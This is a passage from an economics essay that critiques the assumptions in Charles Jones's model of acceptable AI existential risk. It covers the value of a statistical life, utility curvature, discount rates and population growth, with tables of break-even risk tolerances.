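Dividing by 40 is also a shortcut, because it gives a year of life in 2060 the same value as one now. Suppose a person discounts the future at 1% a year, expects consumption to grow at 2%, and has exactly 40 years left. With γ = 2 and consumption of $40,000, a $10 million VSL then implies v = 7.3, and the acceptable existential risk for a singularity is 6.0%. But people in the growth model face a 1% chance of death every year at any age, so they expect to live another 100 years. If the $10 million covers that longer life, v is only 4.5. With v = 6, the model's assumptions imply a VSL of $13 million.

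Some estimates of v are lower still. *Valuing Life over the Life Cycle* (St-Amour, 2022) uses a model that reproduces how American households behave as they age. It estimates a VSL of about $6 million and values a year of life in good health at $95,000 to $115,000. With annual consumption of $40,000, v would be 2.4 to 2.9, and the acceptable existential risk from a singularity would be 13% to 15%.

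There may be no single value per year of life. Hammitt and Tuncel, in *Monetary values of increasing life expectancy*, offered people three ways to gain the same amount of life expectancy: a lower risk of death for the next ten years, a fixed absolute reduction in risk in every future year, or a fixed proportional reduction in every future year. Almost 90% ranked the options consistently, but they disagreed about which was best. In the AI gamble, the risk comes at once and the longer lives come later, so people with different views about timing could reasonably accept different risks even if they had the same VSL.

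Extinction would also kill people whom wage studies leave out, and Jones uses a 40-year-old to represent them all. *A Tale of the Tails* (2024) notes that the literature covers the trade-offs workers make, while regulators often have to value risks to children and the old. Some have proposed a premium for children because they have longer to live, but this would conflict with how the VSL changes with age in people's actual behaviour. The discounts that others have applied to older people are arbitrary.

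### Why poorer people accept more risk

In the model, everyone has the same utility function, so a poor person values being alive almost as much as a rich one does, but gains more from the same percentage rise in consumption. With γ = 2, an average American gets a utility of 6 from a year of life, and 1% more consumption adds 0.01. Someone who lives on half as much gets 5 from a year of life, and 1% more consumption adds 0.02, so v falls from 6 to 2.5.

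At γ = 2, the acceptable existential risk is inversely proportional to consumption, so infinite wealth would justify a risk of 14% for someone who consumes half the American average and 3.6% for someone who consumes twice the average.

The formula gives implausible results for the world's poor. Utility reaches zero at one-seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year. The model implies that anyone below this level would be no worse off dead, yet billions of people live on less and want to go on living. Jones also cites an argument by the economist Sherwin Rosen that v should not fall below 1, since a person would surely give up a year's consumption in order to have that year's consumption. With γ = 2, v is below 1 for anyone consuming less than about $11,400 a year.

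So the claim that poorer people should accept more risk is plausible within rich countries, but the model can't quantify it for much of humanity, who would share the danger. The actual relationship between income and the VSL is also evidence about γ.

### From 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 3

The trades behind the VSL involve risks of around 1 in 10,000. Jones's tolerances range from about 1 in 50 to more than 1 in 3, which is hundreds or thousands of times larger. The simplest extrapolation assumes that willingness to pay rises in proportion to risk, but this must fail at some point. If a person would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk, they would have to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1-in-100 risk and $3.3 million to avoid a 1-in-3 risk, and few people have $3.3 million.

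*Valuing Life as an Asset, as a Statistic and at Gunpoint* (Hugonnier, Pelgrin and St-Amour, 2022) estimates the most a person would pay to escape certain and immediate death. It uses a model in which people earn, save, buy insurance and spend money on their health, fitted to data on American households. The estimated value of a statistical life (VSL) was $4.98 million, but the "gunpoint value" was only $251,000. This was close to the $300,000 estimate of a person's human capital value, which is the present value of future earnings minus the cost of staying healthy enough to earn them.

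The gunpoint value is low because people can't pay more than they have. It equals a person's savings plus future income, less the cost of bare subsistence. If willingness to pay rose in proportion to risk at the rate the VSL implies, a 5% risk would use up the whole gunpoint value. Hugonnier and colleagues conclude that the VSL is the right measure for small risks spread over many people, but not for the value of a particular life.

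The gunpoint value does not belong in Jones's formula. Spread over 40 years, $251,000 is about $6,300 a year, which would make v 0.16, far below Rosen's minimum of 1, and raise the tolerance for a singularity from 7% to 43%. The gunpoint value also measures how much money people have, whereas the AI gamble offers them wealth to take a risk. How much they could pay to avoid a risk has little bearing on how much they would need to receive to accept it.

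Hugonnier and colleagues chose to measure payments to avoid risk rather than payments to accept it, because no sum would persuade someone without heirs to accept certain death. In their result, the payment is a lump sum to avoid a permanent rise in the yearly death rate, so a 1% risk means an extra 1% chance of death every year for life. Applying the formula in their 2018 paper to a single, immediate risk implies that a person would pay 1% of their net wealth to avoid a 1% risk and 50% to avoid a 50% risk. Because the payment is then proportional to the risk, the implied value of life is the gunpoint value at every level of risk, far below what wage studies find. Their twentyfold gap is therefore a poor guide to a one-time gamble.

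Jones's model uses the VSL to set the utility of life at today's consumption. The utility function then determines what people would pay to avoid larger risks or accept as compensation for taking them, so these amounts aren't proportional to the risk either. The next table shows them for a single, immediate risk of death when γ = 2, v = 6 and incomes are otherwise constant. They are percentages of today's consumption, paid or received every year for life.

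| Risk of death | Straight line from the VSL | Most a person would pay to avoid it | Least a person would take to accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| 1 in 100 | 6% | 5.7% | 6.5% |
| 1 in 20 | 30% | 23% | 46% |
| 1 in 10 | 60% | 38% | 200% |
| 1 in 3 | 200% | 67% | no amount is enough |

For small risks the columns agree. As the risk grows, the amount a person would pay to avoid it levels off, because each payment leaves them poorer and makes the next dollar harder to give up. The compensation they would need to accept the risk rises faster and faster, because each extra dollar matters less as they get richer and they can enjoy the money only if they survive. Above a risk of 1 in 7, no increase in consumption is enough.

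The AI gamble belongs in the last column. Extending the VSL in a straight line implies that people should accept a 1-in-3 chance of death in return for three times today's consumption. But extra money is worth less to people as they get richer, and accounting for this lowers the acceptable risk to below 1 in 6, even for infinite consumption. Jones's figures already include this effect.

They do depend on the utility function being right, and even a perfect study of wages in dangerous jobs could hardly test that, because the risks are small. Under log utility with v = 6, a person would need 0.06% more consumption to accept a 1-in-10,000 risk, the same as with γ = 2. For a 1-in-100 risk, they would need 6.2% more instead of 6.5%. But for a 1-in-3 risk, a 20-fold rise in consumption would be enough, whereas with γ = 2 no rise would be enough.

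The value of life also seems to change with how much danger a person is in. In 1996 the economists John Pratt and Richard Zeckhauser described a "dead anyway" effect, in which people who will probably die pay more for each bit of safety because they have little other use for their money. They thought that the limits of people's wealth would outweigh this effect for large risks. A community near a toxic waste dump might together pay $1 million to cut the number of expected deaths, they argued, but one person who faced the whole risk alone probably wouldn't. *Mortality Risk, Insurance, and the Value of Life* (Bauer, Lakdawalla and Reif, 2018) finds that when people can't fully insure against a long life or poor health, treating an illness can be worth up to five times as much as preventing one, even when both add the same amount of life. Jones's model values a year of life the same whoever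 gains it, so if much of AI's medical benefit came from treating the sick, the model would understate that benefit and the tolerance for existential risk should be higher.

### The same VSL and the price of safety

In his paper on safety spending, Jones uses the VSL to estimate what people would pay to avoid a risk, so the limits of their wealth do matter here. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3% and gave up nearly 4% of GDP by cutting back economic activity. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high, which suggests that spending a similar share of GDP to reduce it could be worthwhile.

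In his rule, the best ratio of safety spending to consumption is the product of three numbers: the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1%, the risk itself, and the value of remaining life in years of consumption. With cautious values of 0.01, 1% and 180, the ratio is 1.8%, so society should spend a little under 2% of GDP on safety.

The full model gives a much larger answer. In the baseline case, there is a 1% chance of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. A 40-year-old will have 30 years left by then, so Jones scales the $10 million down to $7.5 million, which after discounting is worth about 120 years of consumption. To avoid the removable half of the risk, a person would give up 0.5% of that value, or 60% of a year's income.

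A straight-line approximation that accounts for how well the spending works suggests that society should spend 40% of GDP every year for ten years. Jones notes that the approximation isn't valid for sums this large, and his exact solution is 15.8%. Most of the difference comes from diminishing returns to safety spending, which alone would lower the figure to about 21%. The rest arises because each dollar spent on safety makes people's remaining dollars more valuable.

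Optimal spending to reduce the risk is 8.3% of GDP with a VSL of $5 million and 20.2% with $15 million. Valuing one future generation as large as the present one raises the baseline to 29.5%. An error in the VSL moves the results of Jones's two papers in opposite directions. If the true VSL is half of what he assumes, people should accept nearly twice as much risk in exchange for wealth and spend about half as much to reduce it.

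## Choosing the curvature of utility

When AI makes people richer without lengthening their lives, the curvature of utility (γ) matters more than any other input to the model. Raising γ from 1.01 to 2 cuts the acceptable existential risk for a singularity from 93% to 7%. Economists also agree less about γ than about the value of a statistical life, and published estimates of γ range from below 1 to above 20.

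Much of the disagreement arises because γ determines three things in a CRRA utility function. One is how much people dislike gambles over income. Someone with γ = 1 would be indifferent between keeping their present income for life and a 50–50 chance of doubling or halving it. Someone with γ = 2 would refuse a 50–50 chance of doubling their income if the other outcome cut it by more than a third.

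γ also sets how willing people are to move consumption from one year to another, for example by spending less now in order to spend more later. Economists call this willingness the elasticity of intertemporal substitution. Under CRRA utility it equals 1/γ, so a person with a high γ wants to consume about the same amount every year, even when high interest rates reward waiting.

The remaining step is to choose γ, which sets how quickly extra consumption loses value compared with staying alive. This choice drives the result in the AI gamble. Survivors in Jones's model know exactly what they will consume, so nobody faces a gamble over income. If consumption also jumps once and then stays constant, nobody has to choose between spending now and spending later, so the only trade-off left is between consumption and life. Shifting consumption over time matters when incomes grow, because γ then also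 affects the value of growth without AI.

The value-of-life ratio, v, makes this trade easy to follow. A 1% rise in consumption is worth a risk of death of about 1/v percent, or 0.17% when v is 6. A large rise is a long series of 1% steps, each with its own v, and adding them up gives the tolerance for a one-time, permanent rise:

−ln(1 − δ*) = ∫ [1/v(c)] d(ln c)

The integral runs from today's consumption to consumption with AI, and γ affects the answer only through how fast v rises over that range. With log utility, v rises from 6 today to 8.3 at ten times today's consumption, where a further 1% increase in consumption is still worth a 0.12% risk. With γ = 2, v reaches 69 at that point, and the same increase is worth only a 0.014% risk.

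### How far γ moves the tolerance

The first table gives the break-even probability for a one-time, permanent rise in consumption, with v = 6 today and constant incomes otherwise.

| γ | 10% more | Twice as much | Ten times | Fifty times | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 12.1% | 41.9% | 66.9% | 100% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 10.4% | 27.7% | 39.5% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 1.5% | 8.9% | 18.6% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
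| 2 | 1.5% | 7.7% | 13.0% | 14.0% | 14.3% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 5.9% | 7.6% | 7.7% | 7.7% |

For a 10% rise in consumption, γ hardly matters. Even for a doubling, which would take 35 years at ordinary growth, the tolerance stays between 6% and 12% across the whole table. People who expect AI to double incomes can therefore disagree widely about γ and still reach similar answers. The choice of γ matters much more for a tenfold rise, and for infinite consumption the tolerances span nearly every possible value.

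In the second table, incomes grow by 2% a year without AI and the effective discount rate is also 2%. The second and third columns are fractions whose product is the singularity tolerance. The last column is for 10% growth instead of a singularity.

| γ | Share of possible utility people lack today | Part of it that ordinary growth wouldn't deliver | Tolerance, singularity | Tolerance, 10% growth |
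|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 40% | 80% | 32.0% | 17.3% |
| 1.5 | 25% | 67% | 16.7% | 10.3% |
| 2 | 14% | 50% | 7.1% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 8% | 33% | 2.6% | 1.9% |
| 4 | 5% | 25% | 1.3% | 1.0% |

Higher curvature reduces both fractions, most sharply just above γ = 1. The singularity tolerance falls from 93% at γ = 1.01 to 57% at 1.1 and 32% at 1.25. Determining the tolerance in that range would require an estimate of γ accurate to within about 0.1, and no method comes close to that accuracy.

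### Evidence from working hours

People's working hours are evidence about γ because a pay rise gives them a reason to work more and a reason to work less. Suppose a worker's wage rises by 1%. An extra hour of work now earns 1% more, which is a reason to work longer. But the worker is also 1% richer from the hours they already work, which lowers the value of each extra dollar by γ percent. The value of another hour's pay therefore changes by (1 − γ) percent. If γ were 5, people would respond to higher wages by working much less.

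People don't work much less when their wages rise, and *A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities* (Chetty, 2006) uses this to estimate how large γ can be. One complication is that many people also have income that they don't earn by working, so a wage rise increases their total income by a smaller proportion. In the United States, income from capital is about half of income from labour, so γ could be as high as 1.5 even if higher wages never reduced working hours.

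The other complication is that people may enjoy or need more consumption when they work more, in which case γ could be high even if working hours stay steady. Chetty limited this possibility with evidence that spending falls by less than 10% when people lose their jobs. Studies of disability and retirement suggested that the long-run effect is not much bigger, and he set the upper limit at 15%.

Chetty applied his formula to 33 sets of estimates, covering groups from prime-age men to married women and retired people. Assuming no link between work and spending, γ averaged 0.71 and ranged from 0.15 to 1.78. With the strongest link he thought plausible, the average rose to 0.97. For γ to be well above 2, higher wages would have to reduce working hours more sharply than any of the studies found. Some of the higher estimates came from the decline in working hours over the past century, but even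 these fit a γ of 2 or less.

This evidence bears fairly directly on the AI gamble, because a worker choosing their hours weighs consumption against free time, as someone facing the gamble weighs consumption against life. The estimates point towards log utility and the high risk tolerances it implies. However, they assume that people can choose their hours, at least over the long run, and they come entirely from people at present-day incomes.

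### Evidence from gambles over income

Surveys that ask people about risky jobs give much higher values of γ. Barsky, Juster and colleagues (1997), in *Preference Parameters and Behavioral Heterogeneity*, put such questions to participants in the Health and Retirement Study, a large American survey of older people. Most respondents fell into the group least willing to take risks, and the average γ was about 12. People who tolerated more risk in the survey were more likely to smoke, drink, hold shares and go without insurance, although these preferences explained only a small part of the differences in behaviour.

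Some of that caution came from the wording. The safe option was the job respondents already had, and people tend to prefer what they have. In *Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited* (2024), Kimball, Reck and colleagues used a version in which a doctor advises the respondent to move because of allergies, so both jobs are new. One job guarantees the family's current income for life, and the other offers a 50–50 chance of a higher or a lower income. They interviewed 278 Americans by telephone in 2005 and asked 207 of them the same questions six months later, which let them separate lasting preferences from careless or confused answers.

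The average γ was 6.6 when the risky job could double the respondent's income, and 24.4 when the best outcome was a 20% rise. The same people tended to be cautious in both cases (the correlation was 0.87), so the questions seem to measure real differences between people. But a CRRA utility function should give the same γ in both cases, and Kimball and colleagues concluded that CRRA fails even for gambles large enough to matter in macroeconomics.

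Applying such answers to extinction gives strange results. Many careful people would turn down a 50–50 chance of a 20% rise or a 10% cut in lifetime income, which implies a γ above about 4.9. According to the model, these people should also refuse infinite consumption for everyone if it carried a 1% risk of extinction. For someone with a γ of 12, the average in the older survey, the highest acceptable risk is about 1 in 800.

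There are good reasons to doubt the inference. A risky job can leave people poorer, and they may have commitments that make a modest loss painful. A family that can't easily sell its house has to take all of a pay cut out of food, travel and everything else. Chetty's *Consumption Commitments, Unemployment Durations, and Local Risk Aversion* models such commitments, and people in the model are more averse to moderate changes in income than to large ones. The AI gamble in Jones's model never makes survivors poorer, so how much people fear a pay cut has little bearing on it.

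Kimball and colleagues also asked a question that comes closer to what the gamble requires. Respondents compared two families like their own, one with their income and the other with twice as much, and said whether $1,000 would make a bigger difference to the first than $4,000 would to the second. Someone with γ = 2 would say the two amounts matter equally. The average γ was 3.0, and 2.3 when the poorer family had half the respondent's income. These questions involve no risk or delay and measure only how the value of money falls as income rises. The answers support Jones's preferred range of 2 to 3, although respondents had to judge the feelings of other families.

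### Evidence from saving and asset prices

Saving decisions show how willing people are to wait for higher consumption. *Measuring Intertemporal Substitution* (Havranek, 2015) analysed 2,735 estimates of the elasticity of intertemporal substitution from 169 studies. Researchers had too often discarded negative or statistically insignificant results, which raised the average by about 0.5. After Havranek corrected for this, studies of individual asset holders gave an elasticity of 0.3 to 0.4, which corresponds to a γ of roughly 2.5 to 3.3. Studies of whole economies gave zero, which would mean that people do not shift consumption over time for any reward.

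Kimball and colleagues got nearly the opposite answer by asking people whether they would rather pay $200 now for a necessary purchase or a larger sum in a year. They asked once assuming that income would stay the same and again assuming that it would double. The median γ was about 0.6. People's measured willingness to shift consumption over time was also almost uncorrelated with their dislike of income gambles, as it had been in the survey by Barsky and colleagues. If one number determined both kinds of choice, the two measures should have been correlated.

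Asset prices have produced the highest estimates. Shares have returned much more than safe bonds on average, and in the standard model investors would demand such a large premium only if they were extremely averse to risk. Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott, who drew attention to this puzzle in 1985, argued that 10 was a reasonable upper limit for γ. Many economists have since cited them and used 10 in their models, often because a high value helps to explain the premium.

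Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2022), in *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think*, checked such choices against 1,021 estimates from 92 studies. These studies inferred risk aversion from consumption and asset returns and kept it separate from willingness to shift consumption over time. The median estimate was 3.8, but very large values raised the mean to 23. Less precise studies tended to report larger values, which suggests that researchers with noisy data keep trying until they find an effect big enough to be statistically significant. Correcting for this reduced the average about sevenfold. The corrected average was 1 in economics journals and between 2 and 7 in finance journals. The published version, *Relative Risk Aversion* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2025), gives the same corrected figures.

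Elminejad and colleagues warn against using an average risk aversion of 1 to justify log utility. Log utility would also fix the elasticity of intertemporal substitution at 1, when the best estimate is about one-third. A CRRA function therefore can't match both an average risk aversion of 1 and people's saving behaviour. With γ = 3, it can match both saving behaviour and the finance estimates of risk aversion, because it implies an elasticity of one-third and those estimates range from 2 to 7.

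Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, points out that choices between gambles reveal which gamble a person prefers, but not how much better off it makes them. Two people could make identical choices even if an extra $1,000 adds much more to one person's wellbeing than to the other's. Inferring wellbeing from these choices requires assuming that people are neutral towards risks to their wellbeing itself.

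Hammitt's objection matters most for a social planner who adds up the welfare of different people. Someone deciding on the AI gamble for themselves only needs to rank gambles, which expected utility theory is designed for. The theory also requires them to use one utility function to rank both income gambles and gambles with their life, though. Studies of jobs or shares can't test whether they do, but evidence on how people trade money against danger can, at least for small risks.

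### Does the value of life rise as fast as the model implies?

Jones chooses the utility function so that v is 6 for the average American. He doesn't fit it to how the value of life differs between richer and poorer people, so this relationship provides an independent test. In the model, a year of life is worth u(c)/u′(c) dollars. If consumption rises by 1%, u(c) rises by 1/v percent and u′(c) falls by γ percent, so the value of a year of life rises by about

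γ + 1/v percent.

Economists call this number an income elasticity. With v = 6 it is 1.2 for log utility, 2.2 for γ = 2 and 3.2 for γ = 3. If someone's consumption doubles from today's American average, the dollar value of a year of their life should rise to 2.2 times its original level under log utility, 4.3 times with γ = 2 and 8.5 times with γ = 3. Chetty notes that Louis Kaplow used the same relationship in 2005 to put a limit on γ, since rich people would pay far more than others to protect their lives if money lost its value quickly.

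Published estimates of the income elasticity of the VSL are mostly well below 2.2. In 2003, W. Kip Viscusi and Joseph Aldy reviewed wage studies from many countries and estimated it at 0.5 to 0.6. Viscusi and Clayton Masterman later estimated 0.5 to 0.7 for the United States and slightly above 1 for other countries. Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn found a higher elasticity for the United States from 1940 to 1980, 1.5 to 1.7 relative to national income per person.

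Each elasticity implies a γ equal to the elasticity minus 1/v. An elasticity of 0.6 implies γ = 0.43, which would make a tenfold rise in consumption worth a 44% risk of extinction. An elasticity of 1 implies γ = 0.83 and an acceptable risk of 32%. An elasticity of 1.6 implies γ = 1.43 and an acceptable risk of 20%, compared with 13% for γ = 2. With γ = 0.43 or 0.83, utility has no upper limit, so infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. With γ = 1.43, a singularity would justify a 19% risk if incomes would otherwise grow by 2% a year.

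The lowest estimates deserve some scepticism. Studies that compare workers at one moment often measure income badly or capture only temporary differences, and both errors bias the elasticity towards zero. Better-paid workers may also differ from others in how much they mind danger. Costa and Kahn's comparison is closer to the AI gamble because they follow a whole country as it becomes richer, but it covers only a few decades, in which workplace safety changed along with income. Even their highest figure implies a γ of about 1.5, below Jones's 2. By this test, his cautious results are too cautious, and a singularity tolerance of 15% to 20% fits the evidence better than 7%.

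A lower γ would also make the model more plausible for poor people. Utility reaches zero at a consumption level of about $5,700 a year with γ = 2, about $2,100 with γ = 1.43, and $100 with log utility. With γ = 3 the level is about $11,000, which is a good reason to be wary of that value too.

The result of the test also affects who should accept the most risk. Jones argues that poorer people should accept more risk because v rises with income, but v rises with income only if the elasticity is above 1. At 1, v is the same for everybody, and rich and poor people should accept equal risks for the same percentage gain. Below 1, v is lower for the rich, so they should accept more risk. If the American estimates of 0.5 to 0.7 are right, Jones's conclusion about rich and poor people within the United States is backwards.

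### From today's incomes to fifty times as much

All of this evidence comes from people at roughly present-day incomes. According to the research organisation Equitable Growth (2025), academics know little about the value of extra income below about $14,000 or above about $140,000 a year, after taxes and benefits and adjusted for household size. About 85% of American households fall between these two figures. The upper figure is 3.5 times average American consumption of $40,000. A tenfold rise in consumption would take the average person to $400,000 a year, and a fiftyfold rise to $2 million.

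A CRRA function assumes that γ stays the same at all of these levels. If γ is instead 2 up to $140,000 and utility is logarithmic beyond that, the function is still identical to Jones's within the range where evidence exists. A tenfold rise in consumption then justifies a risk of 14.5% instead of 13%, and a fiftyfold rise justifies 20% instead of 14%. But infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction, because utility no longer has an upper bound.

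The opposite change matters as much. If utility is logarithmic up to $140,000 and γ is 2 beyond it, a tenfold rise is worth 24% and infinite consumption is worth 27% instead of 100%. So evidence from present-day incomes can narrow the answer for a doubling and perhaps for a tenfold rise, but it can't settle what a singularity is worth. Whether utility has a ceiling depends on how people would feel at levels of consumption that nobody has studied or ever reached.

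It's not obvious whether γ should rise or fall. People might run out of things worth buying, which would raise it. New products could instead keep extra money valuable, and an AI that can produce infinite consumption would presumably invent many of them. A constant γ is a compromise, and economists use it mainly because it is simple.

### Separating the three jobs

People's dislike of income gambles is weak evidence of their willingness to shift consumption over time, so a single parameter for both is hard to defend. Around 1990, Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin, and separately Philippe Weil, introduced preferences that give each its own parameter, and financial economists now use them widely. Juan Carlos Córdoba and Marla Ripoll have applied such preferences to the value of life.

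A simplified version shows what this does to the AI gamble. First convert each possible future into a constant level of consumption, C, that a person would like equally well. The elasticity of intertemporal substitution determines this conversion. Then multiply C by (1 − δ)^v to account for the risk of death. With v = 6, a 1% risk of death is as bad as losing about 6% of consumption for life, so the calculation still matches the VSL. The break-even probability is

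δ* = 1 − [C(without)/C(with)]^(1/v)

Dislike of income gambles would have a separate parameter, but this never enters the formula because survivors know what they will consume.

Suppose that a society discounts the future at 2% a year, that its elasticity of intertemporal substitution is one-half, and that AI raises growth from 2% to 10%. The path without AI is then as good as constant consumption at 2 times today's level, and the path with AI is as good as constant consumption at 6 times today's level. The acceptable risk is 1 − (2/6)^(1/6), or 16.7%, compared with 4.9% under CRRA utility with γ = 2, which has the same elasticity. With an elasticity of one-third, which Havranek's analysis supports, the acceptable risk is 10.3%, compared with 1.9% under CRRA utility with γ = 3.

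Saving behaviour is therefore weak evidence for a low tolerance of existential risk. People may be very reluctant to shift consumption between years and still be willing to risk their lives for a large rise in consumption. Jones's low figures for γ = 2 or 3 also require evidence that life becomes rapidly more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer.

But in the simplified version, v stays at 6 however rich people become, so the value of life rises in proportion to consumption, and infinite consumption again justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Anyone who finds that conclusion unacceptable has to let v rise with income, as CRRA utility does when γ is above 1. Viscusi and Masterman's international estimates imply that v barely rises with income, while Costa and Kahn's imply that it rises substantially. If v is 6 today and the value of life has a constant elasticity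 of 1.6 with respect to consumption, the acceptable risk is at most about 24%, even for infinite consumption and with no other growth. With an elasticity of 1.1, the limit is 81%.

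## Choosing the discount rate and the world without AI

Jones also sets the effective discount rate, R, at 2% and assumes that humanity would never go extinct without AI. Changing either assumption changes the break-even probability, and a lower R can raise or lower it.

### What a lower discount rate does

The discount rate R equals ρ − b + m, where ρ is pure time preference, b is the birth rate and m is the death rate. The acceptable existential risk depends only on this total unless AI changes one of its parts, for example by making people live longer.

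The discount rate cancels out of Jones's years-of-use model because consumption there jumps once and then stays constant, so a lower rate raises the gains and the losses in the same proportion.

In the one-time model, consumption keeps growing without AI, so the gap between the two worlds is widest at the start and shrinks as ordinary growth catches up. The loss from extinction doesn't shrink, because a year of life in the distant future is worth at least as much as one now. Lowering R gives more weight to later years, when AI adds little but extinction would still be a great loss.

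With γ = 2 and v = 6, a singularity adds 25 units of welfare at R = 2% and extinction would destroy 350, so the tolerance is 25/350, or 7.1%. At R = 0.5%, the gain rises to 40 units but the loss rises to 1,400, so the tolerance falls to 2.9%. The tolerance approaches zero as R approaches zero.

| R | γ = 2, singularity | γ = 3, singularity | γ = 2, 10% growth | γ = 1, 10% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
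| 0.5% | 2.9% | 0.9% | 2.2% | 61.5% |
| 1% | 4.8% | 1.5% | 3.5% | 50.0% |
| 2% | 7.1% | 2.6% | 4.9% | 36.4% |
| 4% | 9.5% | 3.8% | 5.7% | 23.5% |

In the last column, patience has the opposite effect. Log utility has no ceiling, so the utility gap between a society that grows at 10% a year and one that grows at 2% keeps widening, and most of the benefit from AI lies in the distant future. People who care more about the future should therefore accept more risk. The argument that concern for future generations justifies caution about AI works only if γ is above 1, at least when wealth is AI's sole benefit.

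### When AI also lengthens lives

Jones tests a lower discount rate by reducing ρ − b from 1% to −0.45%. It can be negative because births subtract from it. For example, a planner with no time preference at all would have this rate if births each year equalled 0.45% of the population. The death rate without AI stays at 1%, so R falls from 2% to 0.55%. Jones reports these tolerances for a singularity:

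| γ | R = 2%, death rate unchanged | R = 2%, death rate halved | R = 0.55%, death rate unchanged | R = 0.55%, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 93.4% | 95.1% | 91.0% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 30.4% | 3.1% | 91.2% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 26.9% | 0.9% | 91.0% |

If AI brings only wealth, a more patient planner with γ = 2 should accept less than half as much risk as before. If AI also halves the death rate, the same planner should accept three times as much, and would accept a 90% chance that everyone dies.

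The reversal happens because halving the death rate lowers R by half a percentage point, whatever its starting value. At the usual R, this is a cut from 2% to 1.5%, which raises the discounted length of the future from 50 years to 67. At the lower R, it is a cut from 0.55% to 0.05%, which raises the discounted length from 182 years to 2,000. That increase would justify a 91% risk even if every year were equally good. The choice of γ hardly matters here because nearly all the gain comes from extra years of life.

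It's doubtful whether anyone who cares about the future should accept this result. In the example with no time preference, the population shrinks by 0.55% a year without AI, because deaths outnumber births, and by only 0.05% a year with AI. Most of the 2,000 years are therefore lived by people who would not be born without AI, because the model assumes that births stay proportional to population forever. When Jones instead fixes the number of births and doubles lifespans, the tolerance with no discounting is 50%. That is still very high, but the other 41 percentage points depend on how a planner values a larger population.

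AI might also change the birth rate. The blogger harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, replaces births and deaths in Jones's formula with a single rate of population growth. For a singularity, the tolerance then rises linearly with population growth after AI, until the planner would accept any level of risk. With γ = 2 and Jones's other inputs, each cut of 0.1 points in R after AI adds 4.6 percentage points to the tolerance, which reaches 100% when R is zero.

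To avoid this, harsimony gives extra people less weight as the population grows. With population growth of 1% without AI and 2% with it, the tolerance is 52% if welfare rises in proportion to population, 36% if it rises with the logarithm of population, and 8% if it follows a function that flattens out faster. These figures depend on settings such as the starting population, which have no obvious right value. But they show that a planner who values the future highly could tolerate a large or small risk, depending on a question in population ethics that evidence about wages or saving cannot answer.

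### What interest rates allow

So far, R and γ have varied independently. Interest rates link them, because both affect how much people save. Suppose someone saves a dollar for a year at interest rate r. Next year they expect to be richer by g percent, so each dollar will be worth γ × g percent less to them. They also mark down next year's welfare by ρ. They will be content with their saving only if the interest makes up for both:

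r = ρ + γg

Economists call this the Ramsey rule. If r is 5% and consumption grows by 2% a year, then γ = 1.5 requires ρ = 2%, while γ = 2 requires ρ = 1%. With a constant population, births and deaths cancel and R equals ρ. The next table gives the tolerance for a singularity at v = 6 when the model must match an interest rate.

| γ | r = 4% | r = 5% | r = 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12.5% | 16.7% | 18.8% |
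| 2 | 0% | 4.8% | 7.1% |
| 2.25 | impossible | 2.0% | 4.4% |
| 2.5 | impossible | 0% | 2.5% |
| 3 | impossible | impossible | 0% |

The impossible cases would require people to care more about next year's welfare than this year's. Where the tolerance is 0%, ρ is exactly zero and an infinite undiscounted future is at stake.

The choice of γ matters more if ρ is set to match an interest rate. With R fixed at 2%, raising γ from 1.5 to 2.25 lowers the tolerance from 16.7% to 5.2%. With the interest rate fixed at 5%, the same increase lowers it to 2.0%, because a higher γ then requires a lower ρ. Jones keeps R at 2% as he varies γ, so his rows imply different interest rates. With a constant population, these are 4% for γ close to 1, 6% for γ = 2 and 8% for γ = 3. Someone who finds 8% implausibly high should doubt his figure of 2.6% for γ = 3, although matching a lower rate would reduce the tolerance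 further.

In their model in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner use ρ = 2%, γ = 1.5 and g = 2%, which they describe as central estimates from macroeconomics. These values imply an interest rate of 5%. In Jones's formula they give a tolerance of 16.7% for a singularity, more than twice his figure for γ = 2. A γ of 1.5 is also close to the maximum of about 1.4 supported by the evidence on how the value of life rises with income.

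It isn't clear which interest rate to use, though. Safe bonds pay much less than shares, and at a safe rate of 2% with growth of 2%, γ can't be above 1, which would make a singularity worth any risk short of certain extinction. The rule also concerns how willing people are to shift consumption between years. Models with a separate parameter for this, such as Epstein and Zin's, can match the interest rate without determining how much extra consumption is worth compared with staying alive.

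### What economists recommend

Market interest rates reflect how people treat their own future, but some economists think governments should give future generations more weight than those rates imply. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed over 200 experts about the social discount rate, which governments use to compare the present costs of long-term projects with their later benefits. It asked separately about pure time preference, the effect of future people being richer, and the interest rate on safe assets.

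Drupp and colleagues report that the experts' median recommended discount rate was 2%, and that over three-quarters of them found that rate acceptable. The working-paper version gives a mean of 2.27% and a range from 0% to 10%. Most of the experts didn't follow the simple Ramsey rule, and they gave ethical considerations more weight than market evidence.

The 2% social discount rate doesn't support Jones's R of 2%, because the two rates measure different things. The social discount rate applies to money and reflects that a dollar will matter less to richer people, so it corresponds to r in the model. R applies to welfare, and the growth model already accounts for people getting richer. With a constant population, R corresponds to pure time preference.

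The experts disagreed much more about pure time preference. Their most common answer was zero, the median was 0.5% and the mean was 1.1%, according to the passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How much do the experts wish to discount the future by?* (2018). With γ = 2, v = 6 and a constant population, these rates imply an acceptable existential risk from a singularity of zero, 2.9% and 5.1% respectively, all below Jones's 7.1%.

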